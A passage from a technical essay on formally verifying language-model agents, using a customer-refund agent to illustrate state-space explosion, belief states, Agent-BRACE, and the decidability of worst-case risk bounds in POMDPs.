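Truncation removes almost all of the replies but still leaves far too many to list. With greedy decoding and deterministic tools, however, each starting state leads to only one path. Suppose the refund agent always looks up the order, issues a refund if the order was delivered and is within the window, and then stops. There are 16 starting states, so 16 test runs cover every possible outcome. Four runs end in a refund, and three of those refunds are unsafe because the customer is an impostor, the order was already refunded, or both. Weighting the runs by the initial distribution gives the exact risk of an unsafe refund, which is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.0975, or about 7%.

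If the agent also asked the security question once in every run, the customer's answer could be right or wrong, and a complete check would take 32 runs. The main difficulty is that customers write different complaints. There are about 10^265 possible opening messages of 50 tokens, and each has its own path under greedy decoding. The method also requires the deployed service to always return the same tokens for the same context, which a verifier should test.

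### What current model checkers can list

Most current model checkers keep an explicit list of all states and transitions in memory, according to *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a shared file format for such lists. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), which compares verification tools, reports that the memory needed for the states grows in proportion to their number. The largest two-player game in that comparison had 17 million states, and only one of the seven tool configurations solved it within the limits of ten minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory.

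Model checkers often run out of memory before they run out of time. In *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), Storm's standard engine had 30 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory for each of 96 benchmark problems. It solved 73, ran out of memory on 16 and ran out of time on three. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) adds that a larger chain needs more rounds of computation, and that model checkers slow down considerably once the chain no longer fits into memory.

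Hartmanns and Hermanns got around the memory limit by keeping most of the model on disk and loading one part at a time. Their largest model had 3.5 billion states. The analysis took less than eight hours and used 2 gigabytes of memory and 30 gigabytes of disk space, or under nine bytes of disk per state.

With a vocabulary of 200,000, a window of just two tokens gives 40 billion contexts, more than ten times the size of that model. Under full sampling, each context also has 200,000 successors. Better hardware won't close this gap, because even if each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could store one context, they could hold all contexts only up to a length of 15 tokens.

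Larger models with a regular structure, such as the Bluetooth ones, are manageable only if a short description generates all their states and transitions. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that PRISM reads compact descriptions of models with tens of millions of states in seconds. When they wrote out a random model state by state in PRISM's language, PRISM couldn't read even 100,000 states within an hour. Their file format makes such lists much faster to load, but someone still has to produce them. A language model's transition probabilities come from a very large number of learned weights, which nobody knows how to turn into a short PRISM program.

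Keeping less of the text in each state can make the number of states small enough to check. Pethkar and colleagues base most of their theory on a chain whose state is only the latest token. Here that chain would have 200,000 states, which a model checker could handle easily. But they acknowledge that real language models don't satisfy this assumption, because the next token usually depends on much more than the last one. For the refund agent, the state would be "yes" both when a customer has just confirmed their identity and when a customer has just admitted that they already received a refund.

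### When the count is infinite

A fixed vocabulary and a fixed window keep the number of contexts finite. The count becomes infinite when some other part of the joint state has no limit. An agent may keep a notes file that it can extend forever, or customers may always be able to add orders to the database. The same happens if the modeller uses the full token history as the state, with no limit on its length. (A belief about a hidden fact is a probability, so the number of possible beliefs can be infinite even when there are few hidden states.)

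Volk and colleagues use Stormvogel, a Python library that builds a model by starting from the initial state and exploring successors until it finds no new states. With an unbounded counter or list, this search may never end. The library therefore stops at a preset maximum, and users have to make sure that their model is finite.

A storage quota is an easy way to make the state space finite. If the notes file can't exceed one megabyte, it has about 10^2,408,240 possible contents. An algorithm that lists all the states and solves the reachability equations would eventually finish, but no computer could run it to the end, so the quota doesn't make the model checkable. Anyone verifying a model should therefore check how many states it has, even when a paper's definition begins with "a finite set of states".

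An infinite chain can be easy to check. Suppose the three-state refund chain also included a count of all tickets since the agent's launch, which the agent never saw. The chain would have infinitely many states, but an open ticket would go wrong with probability 0.1 at every value of the counter, so a verifier could leave the counter out. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* describes an engine that can compute bounds on reachability probabilities for some infinite MDPs by grouping states together. A quota on the notes file doesn't justify leaving out any of the notes, since a single line such as "this customer is always entitled to a refund" could change what the agent does next.

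## The agent's beliefs about what it cannot see

Planners for POMDPs have long avoided listing contexts by replacing the history with a belief. Until the refund agent issues a refund, its belief consists of 16 probabilities, one for each combination of the four hidden facts, no matter how long the conversation has been.

### Updating a belief

Kaelbling and colleagues give a formula for the update. If the agent holds belief b, takes action a and observes o, its new belief in each state e′ is:

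b′(e′) = P(o | a, e′) · Σ P(e′ | e, a) · b(e) / P(o | a, b)

The sum runs over all old states e and gives the probability that the action led to e′. The formula multiplies this by the chance of observing o in e′, then divides by the overall probability of o so the new beliefs add up to 1.

In the refund illustration, suppose the agent asks the security question and the customer gets it wrong. Asking changes nothing in the environment, so only the answer affects the agent's beliefs. Genuine customers make up 95% of the total and answer wrongly with probability 0.1, while impostors make up 5% and answer wrongly with probability 0.8. The probability of a wrong answer is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.135. The agent's belief that the customer is an impostor rises from 0.05 to (0.05 × 0.8) / 0.135, or about 0.30, and its belief that a refund would be unsafe rises from 0.0975 to about 0.33. A right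 answer would have lowered these beliefs to about 0.01 and 0.06.

The result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. If impostors had bought the answers and were right 90% of the time, like genuine customers, a wrong answer would carry no information and the correct belief would still be 0.05.

### How many beliefs there are

A belief assigns a probability to each of the 16 states. The probabilities must add up to 1, so 15 of them determine the last. Because they can vary continuously, there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Rounding every probability to a multiple of one tenth leaves few enough beliefs that a model checker could handle them. There are 3,268,760, one for each way to distribute ten tenths among the 16 states.

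But rounding to tenths removes the states the verifier is looking for, those in which a refund would be unsafe. The rounded belief nearest to the refund agent's starting belief puts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three states in which the customer is genuine and nobody has refunded the order, so all the unsafe-refund states get probability zero. No later answer can restore them, because the update multiplies their probabilities, which are already zero. Rounding to hundredths is less crude, but it gives about 2.4 × 10^18 beliefs.

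Even a single belief becomes hard to store as the number of hidden facts grows. Thirty yes-or-no facts have 2^30 combinations, or about a billion hidden states. At eight bytes per probability, one exact belief would take 8.6 gigabytes.

A run can reach only some of these beliefs. The starting belief is fixed, and the actions and observations so far determine each later one, so there are at most (actions × observations)^t different beliefs after t steps. The refund agent has three tools that don't move money, with eight possible results between them. Each result can come from only one tool, so ten calls to them lead to at most 8^10 beliefs, or about 1.1 billion.

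The refund agent can actually reach only 756 beliefs within ten such calls, because repeating a lookup adds no information and the order of right and wrong answers to the security question doesn't matter. But this depends on the calls having few possible results. If the customer can reply with any message of 50 tokens, the bound exceeds 10^265 after one step.

### Why a planner needs only the belief

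*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) gives the standard proof that a belief is enough for optimal planning. If two histories justify the same belief, any action has the same probabilities of leading to each next state and observation after either history, so the updated beliefs are the same too. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so any plan has the same expected reward after both histories. An action that is best after one is therefore best after the other, and some optimal policy depends only on the belief.

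Kaelbling and colleagues turn a POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for a belief is the average reward over the hidden states, weighted by the probability the belief assigns to each. They acknowledge that this seems to reward an agent merely for believing that things are going well. But a belief computed from a correct model matches the true probabilities, so this average is the agent's true expected reward.

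Suppose a proper refund earns 10 points, an unsafe one loses 60, and refusing scores 0. Refunding is then worthwhile only if the probability that it is unsafe is below 1/7, or about 0.14. That probability is 0.0975 at the start but rises to 0.33 after a wrong answer, so the agent should no longer refund. The most probable single state after the wrong answer is still a valid claim from a genuine customer, so an agent that planned only for that state would issue the refund. This is why Kaelbling and colleagues keep the whole distribution.

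They also show how to deal with the infinite number of beliefs when the number of steps is fixed. There are then finitely many plans of the form "ask, refund if the answer is right, otherwise refuse". The value of each plan is a weighted average over the hidden states, so an algorithm can work out which plan is best in each region of the belief space. (Without a limit on the number of steps, some planning questions are undecidable.)

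### Treating the facts as independent

Storing one probability per fact takes 30 numbers for 30 facts instead of about a billion. For the refund agent, it takes four numbers instead of 15. This loses nothing at first, because the four facts start out independent and a payment check or a security question gives information about only one of them.

An observation that depends on two facts at once can make them dependent. Suppose the payment provider flags a ticket exactly when the order was already refunded or the customer is an impostor. Once the flag appears, the agent's belief in each fact rises to 0.05 / 0.0975, or 0.51. An agent that had stored only these two numbers would multiply 0.49 by 0.49 and conclude that a refund was safe with probability 0.24, even though the flag makes it certain that a refund is unsafe.

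*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) states that, in general, keeping a separate belief about each part loses no information if the parts start out independent and each observation updates every part separately. Its main example has five hidden processes with three states each. The joint belief takes 3^5 − 1 = 242 numbers, but separate beliefs take only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10.

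*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends this to agents that react to each other, as a customer and a service agent do. An observer who sees everything they exchange can keep a separate belief about each agent. But the paper also shows that grouping messages into broader categories can make the two beliefs dependent again. A verifier who sorts customers' messages into types to save space may therefore need a larger belief.

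Rodriguez, Parr and Koller consider exact beliefs intractable for large problems but note that approximate beliefs can often stay fairly close to them. That may be good enough for a planner. A verifier looking for rare violations needs more accuracy, because an approximate belief of 0 is very close to an exact belief of 0.001 but wrongly rules the violation out.

### Same belief, different wording

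An optimal policy can ignore how a message is worded, but a deployed language model may not.

Suppose half of the refund agent's customers write calmly and half threaten to leave a bad review. If impostors and genuine customers are equally likely to make threats, tone is not evidence of fraud, and calm and threatening messages lead to the same belief. But the language model might still issue a refund with probability 0.1 per turn to a calm customer and 0.7 to a threatening one.

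A verifier who merged the two histories would use the average refund probability, 0.4 per turn. Over two turns, the merged model gives a refund probability of 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. The true probabilities are 0.19 for calm customers and 0.91 for threatening ones, which average 0.55. The merged model's figure is too high because it doesn't account for the fact that a customer still waiting after the first turn is probably calm. Merging histories is exact only if the agent's future behaviour is also the same after each of them.

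Beliefs do suffice for a bound over all possible policies, because the policy most likely to cause a violation doesn't need to depend on the wording either. The bound can be very loose, though. The worst policy for the refund agent issues two refunds, and the second is always unsafe, so the bound is 1. If the surrounding program allowed only one refund per ticket, the bound would fall to 0.0975.

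### Beliefs inside the network

Wording would matter less if language models computed something like a belief internally and acted on it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found the first evidence of such beliefs. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on symbols from hidden Markov models, which are Markov chains that emit a symbol at each step while their state stays hidden. They then used linear regression to predict the correct belief from the networks' activations, the numbers they compute internally.

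For a process with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues found the same pattern in a two-dimensional projection of the network's 64 activations. For another process, some different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol, but the network still represented them differently. This was visible only in the activations of all layers together. The last layer, which produces the output, had lost some of the distinctions.

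*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six openly available language models. The researchers prompted each model with 20,000 symbols from each of 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. Linear regression explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the correct beliefs. When the researchers altered the activations to encode a different belief, the model's predictions moved towards those that fit the new belief. They acknowledge that this effect might come only from the part of the belief that determines the next symbol.

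The models' actual predictions were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B's were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that looks only at the last three to five symbols. Balcells and colleagues conclude that the output only imperfectly reflects the information in the activations. They had selected processes that the models could predict well.

The fit is weaker on more natural text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary text while a hidden variable with eight states slightly altered its activations. A small transformer trained on this text learned to track the variable, but linear regression explained only 49% of the variation in the correct beliefs. It identified the current state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer that knew exactly how the variable affected the writing.

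Networks may also treat facts as independent when they aren't. Shai and colleagues replaced some of the training symbols with random ones, which made the correct beliefs about the five processes depend on each other. The transformers still began by learning separate beliefs about each process, using about ten dimensions in total, and added more dimensions only later in training, if at all. An agent that treated the facts about the flagged refund ticket as independent in this way would underestimate the risk.

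These experiments all involve predicting symbols or text, not choosing tool calls. They show that a network's activations contain a belief, but those activations can also contain information about the customer's tone. A verifier would need to know that, for a fixed belief, the tone doesn't affect whether the agent issues a refund. One way to test this is to write pairs of histories that justify the same belief in different words and compare how often the agent issues a refund after each.

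### Asking a model for its beliefs

Dixon proposes checking an agent's beliefs separately from its actions. He treats the language model as an approximate Bayesian filter, a procedure that turns incoming information into a belief. In the test case, an OpenAI model received market data and its own previous probabilities, and returned new probabilities for five states of the economy. Separate formulas then turned these into return forecasts and a portfolio, so wording could affect the trades only through the stated probabilities.

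The test covered 18 periods. Nobody can observe the true state of the economy, so Dixon labelled each period afterwards from market returns. The following table includes the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the state occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The last column gives the score a forecaster would get by stating the observed share every time.

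| State | Average stated probability | Share of periods | Brier score | Score for always stating the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI boom | 0.074 | 0.278 | 0.255 | 0.201 |
| Soft landing | 0.075 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.173 |
| Inflation shock | 0.165 | 0.167 | 0.142 | 0.139 |
| Recession | 0.136 | 0 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Crisis | 0.550 | 0.333 | 0.336 | 0.222 |

The model greatly overestimated the probability of a crisis. Dixon describes the inflation result as almost perfect calibration, because the model's average probability matches the share of periods that were inflationary. But its Brier score is slightly worse than that of always forecasting that share, so there is no sign that the model could tell which periods those were. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody knew the shares in advance. Dixon calls the results exploratory because there are so few periods.

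Dixon's companion paper, *Belief at Risk* (2026), treats the language model's probabilities as evidence and multiplies them by a prior belief, with an adjustable weight for how far to trust the model. It doesn't assume that the model follows Bayes' rule. The formula works if the model's probabilities reflect only the new evidence, but it counts the prior twice if they already include it. Suppose a language model correctly reported a 0.30 probability of an impostor after the wrong security answer. Multiplying the odds by the prior odds again, at full weight, would give a probability of about 0.02, so the wrong answer would make the customer look more trustworthy than before.

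Both papers list sensitivity to prompt wording as a risk, but neither measures it. When a language model chooses the actions itself, as the refund agent does, the probabilities it states when asked may be only weakly related to its next tool call.

### Making the agent act on a written belief

A developer can instead make the agent act on a written belief. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent into two language models. After each observation, a belief model rewrites a list of short claims about the world, such as "the east exit leads to the hallway". Each claim has one of seven certainty labels, from "confirmed" to "unknown". A policy model then chooses the next action using the goal, this list and the latest observation, without seeing the earlier history.

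Singh and colleagues trained the two models together with reinforcement learning. The policy model received a reward for completing the task. The belief model's reward also depended on whether its claims were correct and up to date, as judged by another language model, and on whether it used the full range of labels. They trained the models on one kind of text adventure game, in which the player explores rooms and collects objects, and tested them on harder games of that kind and on two other kinds, with 200 games of each. The table shows average success rates for two small base models.

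| Agent | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Trained to act on the full history | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Agent-BRACE with only two certainty labels | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Agent-BRACE with a fixed belief model | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Fixed model that writes a plain summary | 39.4% | 45.3% |

The written belief therefore improved performance on average while keeping the context at a nearly constant length. But with Qwen3-4B, the agent that used the full history did better on cooking games, 75.5% to 69.0%. The certainty labels seem useful, since even a fixed belief model with labels did 11 to 12 points better than a plain summary.

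The labels were not very accurate as probabilities. Their Brier score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over the first 15 steps of a game, but that is still worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Singh and colleagues mistakenly describe it as well below 0.25. Part of the problem is that their scoring counts "unknown" as a probability of about zero, while the judge found that 68% of the claims labelled "unknown" were true in the early steps and 54% in the later ones. Claims labelled "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time.

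Agent-BRACE makes a verifier's task easier because old messages can affect the policy only through the written belief. But the policy model still reads the latest observation word for word, so a threat in the customer's last message could change its decision. The belief is also free text of up to 1,024 tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, that allows about 10^5,428 different texts.

A stricter version for the refund agent could use a form that gives each of the four hidden facts one of the seven labels, so there would be only 7^4 = 2,401 possible forms. If the policy model saw nothing else, a verifier could query it on every form and record the probability of each action. The verifier would still have to find out how the belief model fills in the form from customers' messages. The belief model might choose different labels for two customers who gave the same evidence in different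 words.

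## Which questions an algorithm can answer

A verifier might ask how likely the refund agent, as deployed, is to issue an unsafe refund, or how high that probability could be for any agent with the same tools. If the deployed agent's memory is finite, an algorithm can always compute its risk, but no algorithm can compute the worst case over all possible agents for every environment, even among environments with only nine states.

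A question is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer for every input in finite time, and undecidable if no algorithm does. Undecidability applies to a whole class of models, so a particular model in the class may still be easy to check.

### A fixed agent with finite memory

*Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) represents a policy with finite memory as a finite-state controller. The controller has a finite set of memory nodes, a rule that gives the probability of each action for each node and observation, and a rule that picks the next node. A language-model agent fits this definition if its context and any stored notes have a maximum length. Each possible combination of context and notes is then one node.

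A controller with k nodes and an environment with n states form a Markov chain with at most n × k joint states. The verifier solves the reachability equations, at most one for each joint state. Standard elimination solves m linear equations in about m³ arithmetic operations, so the time is polynomial in the number of joint states. Carr and colleagues note that this kind of check scales to billions of states.

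For example, if the refund agent acted only on the short form with certainty labels, there would be at most 57,624 joint states (2,401 possible forms times 24 environment states), which a model checker can handle easily. For an agent that acts on a full context of a million tokens, the question is still decidable, but there are too many joint states for the algorithm to be useful.

Checking a given controller is much easier than finding a good one, so Carr and colleagues use a neural network to propose controllers and a model checker to test them. They train a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, and extract from it a controller with a limited number of nodes. If the controller fails the check, they use the states where it went wrong to decide whether to train the network further or allow more nodes. The method handled POMDPs with up to millions of states, about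 a thousand times more than comparable methods could.

The method is sound, meaning that it never certifies a controller that violates the property. It isn't complete, because it may fail to find a suitable controller even when one exists. The guarantee covers only the extracted controller, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy that controller instead of the original network.

### A fixed agent with unlimited memory

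If the agent can store unlimited information, no general algorithm can determine whether it is safe. The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops (the halting problem).

A two-counter machine is a very simple kind of program with a finite list of instructions and two counters, each holding a non-negative whole number. At each step the machine checks which counters are zero, raises or lowers each by one as instructed, and moves to another instruction. As Rote (2024) explains in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, Minsky showed in 1961 that these machines are as powerful as any computer with unlimited memory. No algorithm can therefore decide whether a given two-counter machine ever halts.

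Any such machine can be turned into a refund agent:

1. Give the agent two files, each containing a row of marks. The number of marks in a file is the value of one counter.
2. Give it tools that check whether a file is empty, add a mark and remove a mark.
3. Put the machine's instructions in the prompt, and have the agent carry them out one at a time.
4. When the machine halts, have the agent issue a refund to a known impostor.

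Suppose the program uses greedy decoding and the language model follows the instructions without mistakes. The probability of an unsafe refund is then 1 if the machine halts and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm that could always determine whether an agent's risk is above one half would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

The agent's context can stay short because it only has to hold the instructions, the agent's place in them and the results of the latest checks. A limited context window therefore doesn't make the question decidable if a tool provides unlimited storage. Nothing in this environment is hidden from the agent, so the question is undecidable only because of the storage.

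A deadline removes the problem by making the number of joint states finite, since within 1,000 steps the agent can add at most 1,000 marks to each file. Some agents with unlimited storage are also easy to verify. For example, if the surrounding program rejects every refund, the agent is safe whatever its files contain.

Research on neural networks that control simulated systems has found a similar difference between questions with and without a deadline. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, study recurrent networks built from piecewise-linear units. In their environments, each action has a set of possible next states with no probabilities attached, and the property being verified must hold whichever state occurs.

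An algorithm can check properties with a deadline, such as "the condition holds after ten steps", by translating the network and environment into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A standard solver then gives a sound and complete answer.

The method is sound but not complete for checking that a condition always holds. It first computes all the actions the network could take as long as the condition has held so far. It then checks whether any of these actions could break the condition from any state that satisfies it. If none can, the condition always holds. If one can, the result is inconclusive, because the network might never take that action in that state. For instance, a refund agent that always identified impostors would still fail this check, because issuing a refund is among its possible actions and would be unsafe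 in some states.

Even a network without memory can be impossible to verify in general. Hosseini and Lomuscio cite an earlier result by Akintunde and colleagues for such networks, about checking properties that involve branching possible futures. The problem is undecidable unless the properties have a deadline, and even then it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The environment's state in these models consists of real numbers, which can store as much information as the two files of marks.

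Dantas and colleagues found no method for verifying language-model agents that is sound, complete and scalable, captures what the requirements mean, and leaves the agent useful. For a fixed agent with finite memory, a method can in theory be both sound and complete, and the main obstacle is the size of the state space. For an agent with unlimited memory and no deadline, no method that always finishes can be both sound and complete.

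### Claims about every possible policy

When a developer replaces the language model or edits the prompt, the agent has a new policy and the old Markov chain no longer describes it. The developer can verify the new version, but a claim that also covers versions nobody has built yet must hold for every policy, or at least a large class of them. The following results concern such claims. They don't rule out certifying a particular deployed agent with finite memory.

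| Question | What an algorithm can do |
|---|---|
| Can any policy reach an unsafe state at all? | Answer by searching a graph, which is fast |
| Can any policy reach one with probability 1? | Answer, but some cases need exponential time |
| Can any policy exceed a given risk within a limited number of steps? | Answer using little memory, but no known method is always fast |
| Can any policy with at most k memory nodes exceed a given risk? | Answer by solving polynomial inequalities |
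| Can any policy exceed a given risk, with no limit on steps or memory? | Undecidable |
| Could a policy that saw the hidden state exceed a given risk? | Answer in polynomial time |

The easiest of these questions is whether any policy can reach an unsafe state at all. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, reduce it to finding a path in a graph, which has an arrow from each state to every state that some action might lead to. A policy can reach an unsafe state only if a path leads there from the starting state, and an agent that picks its actions at random will follow any such path with positive probability.

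The graph depends only on which transitions are possible, so small errors in the estimated probabilities don't matter. For the refund agent, an unsafe refund is possible. If the graph ruled out unsafe refunds, that would be a very strong guarantee, since it would hold for any language model and any prompt. To get that guarantee, the developer would have to make unsafe refunds impossible in the surrounding program.

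Chatterjee and colleagues prove that deciding whether some policy can reach a target with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, as is deciding whether some policy can stay safe with probability 1. EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class. No algorithm can solve every instance of such a problem in polynomial time. The standard method tracks the set of states the system might be in, ignoring their probabilities. A model with 24 states has 2^24 − 1 such sets, or about 17 million.

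In the illustration, any agent that sometimes issues refunds has some chance of issuing an unsafe one. An impostor can answer any number of security questions correctly, so the set of possible states always includes one in which the customer is an impostor.

For some questions, these sets leave out too much. In an example adapted from Chatterjee and colleagues, half of the tickets are harmless forever, and the other half have some chance of going wrong at each step. The two types look the same until something goes wrong. In a model whose only state is "harmless or risky", every step has some chance of going wrong, so every ticket eventually does, even though half of the actual tickets never will.

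### Why the worst-case risk is undecidable

A verifier usually wants to know whether the worst-case risk is above some threshold, such as 1%. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can decide this in general. Given a finite POMDP, a set of target states and a threshold λ between 0 and 1, the problem is to decide whether some policy reaches the target with probability greater than λ. They also proved undecidability for several other objectives, including avoiding certain states and maximising a total or average reward. Their journal article, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), covers runs that never end and runs that end after an unknown number of steps.

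The proof relies on probabilistic finite automata, which are POMDPs whose observations reveal nothing. A deterministic policy for such a POMDP is just a fixed list of actions. If π is the starting distribution, M(a) is the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, and f is a column with 1 for each target state and 0 for the others, the question is whether there are actions a₁, …, aₘ with

π · M(a₁) · M(a₂) · … · M(aₘ) · f > λ

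Any one product is easy to compute, but there are infinitely many lists of actions to try. In 1969, Nasu and Honda published the first proof that this problem is undecidable. Rote found that almost everyone credits the proof to Paz, whose 1971 book reproduced it.

A later proof by Condon and Lipton, which Rote presents in detail, again uses two-counter machines. The policy's actions are symbols, with which it must write out a complete record of a machine's run from start to halt, with each counter value written as a row of marks. The POMDP's hidden state checks this record. It can easily check that the instructions follow each other correctly, but its memory is finite, so it can't count rows of unlimited length to check that a counter changed by the right amount.

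It compares the rows by flipping coins instead. Suppose the record contains a row of i marks and then one of j marks, and the two should be equally long. The checker runs a contest between two imaginary players, Different and Same:

- Different has a red coin, flipped twice for each mark in the first row, and an orange coin, flipped twice for each mark in the second.
- Same has a blue coin and a green coin, each flipped once for every mark in both rows.
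- A player scores if at least one of its coins comes up heads every time and neither of the other player's coins does.

If the rows are equally long, all four coins get the same number of flips, so the players are equally likely to score. With rows of 10 and 22 marks, the red coin gets 20 flips, while the blue and green coins get 32 each. The red coin comes up heads every time with probability 1/2^20, and the chance that at least one of Same's coins does so is at most 2/2^32. Different is therefore at least 2^11 = 2,048 times as likely to score. The checker separately counts in cycles of 12 to catch any difference that isn't a multiple of 12. Any difference it doesn't catch is at least 12, so Different has at least this advantage.

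The checker runs a contest for every pair of counter values it needs to compare. It marks the record correct if Same scores in every contest and incorrect if Different scores in every contest. Usually neither happens, so the policy has to submit the record repeatedly. The checker accepts at the first "correct" result and rejects if ten "incorrect" results come first.

If the machine halts, the policy can keep submitting the true record. Each definite result is then equally likely to be "correct" or "incorrect", so the chance of ten consecutive "incorrect" results is below 0.001, and the policy succeeds with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, every record contains an error, and the checker rejects any sequence of actions with probability at least 0.99. An algorithm that could tell these cases apart would solve the halting problem. The coins must be hidden, because a policy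 that saw them could get a false record accepted by adjusting the length of a row to the flips.

Because the gap is large, no algorithm can always give an approximate answer either. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, state that for any ε between 0 and one half, no algorithm can always tell whether the best achievable probability is at least 1 − ε or at most ε, even when it is guaranteed to be one or the other.

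Undecidability arises even in small models. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2025) proves that emptiness is undecidable for automata with seven states and four actions. The result holds even for one fixed seven-state automaton in which only the starting distribution varies. These automata accept an input if they end in an accepting state. Adding a "stop" action and two final states turns the problem into a reachability question for a POMDP with nine states.

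The refund example has 24 states, but its worst case is easy to find because a policy that issues two refunds always causes a violation.

Although the general problem is undecidable, an algorithm can confirm that a risk is too high, but it can't always confirm that a risk is acceptable, which a safety certificate requires. If some policy exceeds the threshold, it does so within a finite number of steps, so an algorithm that tries all plans of one step, then all plans of two steps and so on will eventually find a plan that exceeds it. If no policy exceeds the threshold, this search never ends.

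### Limits on time and memory

The policies in the undecidability proof need extremely long runs. Rote estimates that if the machine halts after m steps, the policy must submit about 5 × 4^(m²) copies of the record. For a machine that halts after ten steps, that is about 8 × 10^60 copies. Real agents stop much sooner, so a claim about them can include a limit on the number of steps.

With such a limit, the question becomes decidable but is still difficult. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, even if the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

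A polynomial amount of memory is enough because an algorithm can explore the tree of possible actions and observations one branch at a time, storing only the current branch and some running totals. But exploring the whole tree can take exponential time. If the refund agent makes a hundred calls to its three tools that don't move money, there are about 2 × 10^90 possible histories.

A game shows why the problem is so hard. An agent and chance take turns setting yes-or-no variables. At the start, the environment secretly picks one condition at random from a list of conditions on the variables, and the agent succeeds if that condition holds at the end. Since the agent doesn't know which condition was picked, it can be certain of success only if it can satisfy all of them, whatever chance does. Deciding whether it can is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, and the POMDP that represents the game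 is small.

This theorem and the undecidability and EXPTIME results do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of a logic problem. OpenAI refuted the conjecture in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

Threshold questions also become decidable when a policy is limited to at most k memory nodes, for a specific number k. Requiring only finite memory isn't enough, because any finite list of actions already needs only finite memory. Once k is fixed, the verifier can treat the policy's unknown probabilities as variables. The claim that some such policy exceeds the risk threshold then becomes a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, and an algorithm can decide whether that system has a solution. Carr and colleagues cite results that place this kind of problem between NP and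 PSPACE.

The undecidability theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to the class of all language models with a given context window and storage quota. This exception has little practical value, since the system would need variables for every possible context.

Some questions about long-run behaviour, however, are decidable if the agent's memory is finite, even if its size has no stated bound. One example is whether some agent could, with probability 1, eventually stop sending duplicate messages for good. Chatterjee and colleagues show that questions of this form are undecidable with unlimited memory but EXPTIME-complete with finite memory. They prove that if any finite-memory policy succeeds in a model with n states, so does one with at most 2^(6n) memory nodes, which makes the search finite. For 24 states, the limit is about 2 × 10^43 nodes, whereas threshold questions have no such limit.

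### Letting the policy see the hidden state

The usual way to bound the risk over all policies is to assume that the agent can see the full state. Such an agent can ignore the extra information, so it can follow any policy that relies only on observations. The highest risk with full information is therefore at least as high as the highest risk without it. Under this assumption the POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP, and an algorithm can compute its maximum reachability probability in polynomial time.

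This also removes the text from the model. Chatterjee and colleagues note that an agent with full information needs no memory to achieve the best result in an MDP. The verifier therefore needs only the environment states, as long as the transition probabilities and the safety property don't depend on the conversation. In the refund example, that leaves 24 states, whatever the size of the context window.

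The bound can be too high, though. Suppose a customer's account lists two bank cards, one of which a thief added. Each card is equally likely to be the thief's, and the agent cannot find out which one is. The surrounding program allows one refund per ticket, to either card. The two hidden states are "the first card is the thief's" and "the second card is the thief's".

If the agent sees the hidden state, it can always pay the thief, so the maximum risk is 1 in each state and the bound is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Suppose instead that the agent can't see the state, and pays the first card with probability p and the second with probability q. Its risk is then 0.5p + 0.5q. Since p + q is at most 1, the true worst case is 0.5.

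The gap appears because the harmful action differs between the two states. In the original refund example, with one refund allowed per ticket, the harmful action is always to issue the refund. An agent with full information could therefore cause no more unsafe refunds than one with no information that always issued the refund. This makes the bound of 0.0975 exact, and it holds for any language model as long as the tools, the one-refund rule and the mix of customers stay the same.

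The method works only for the maximum risk. If the program forced the agent to pay one of the two cards, an agent with full information could always avoid the thief, so its minimum risk would be 0. The real agent's risk would be 0.5 whatever it did. A verifier who computed the minimum with the hidden state visible would wrongly conclude that a safe policy exists.

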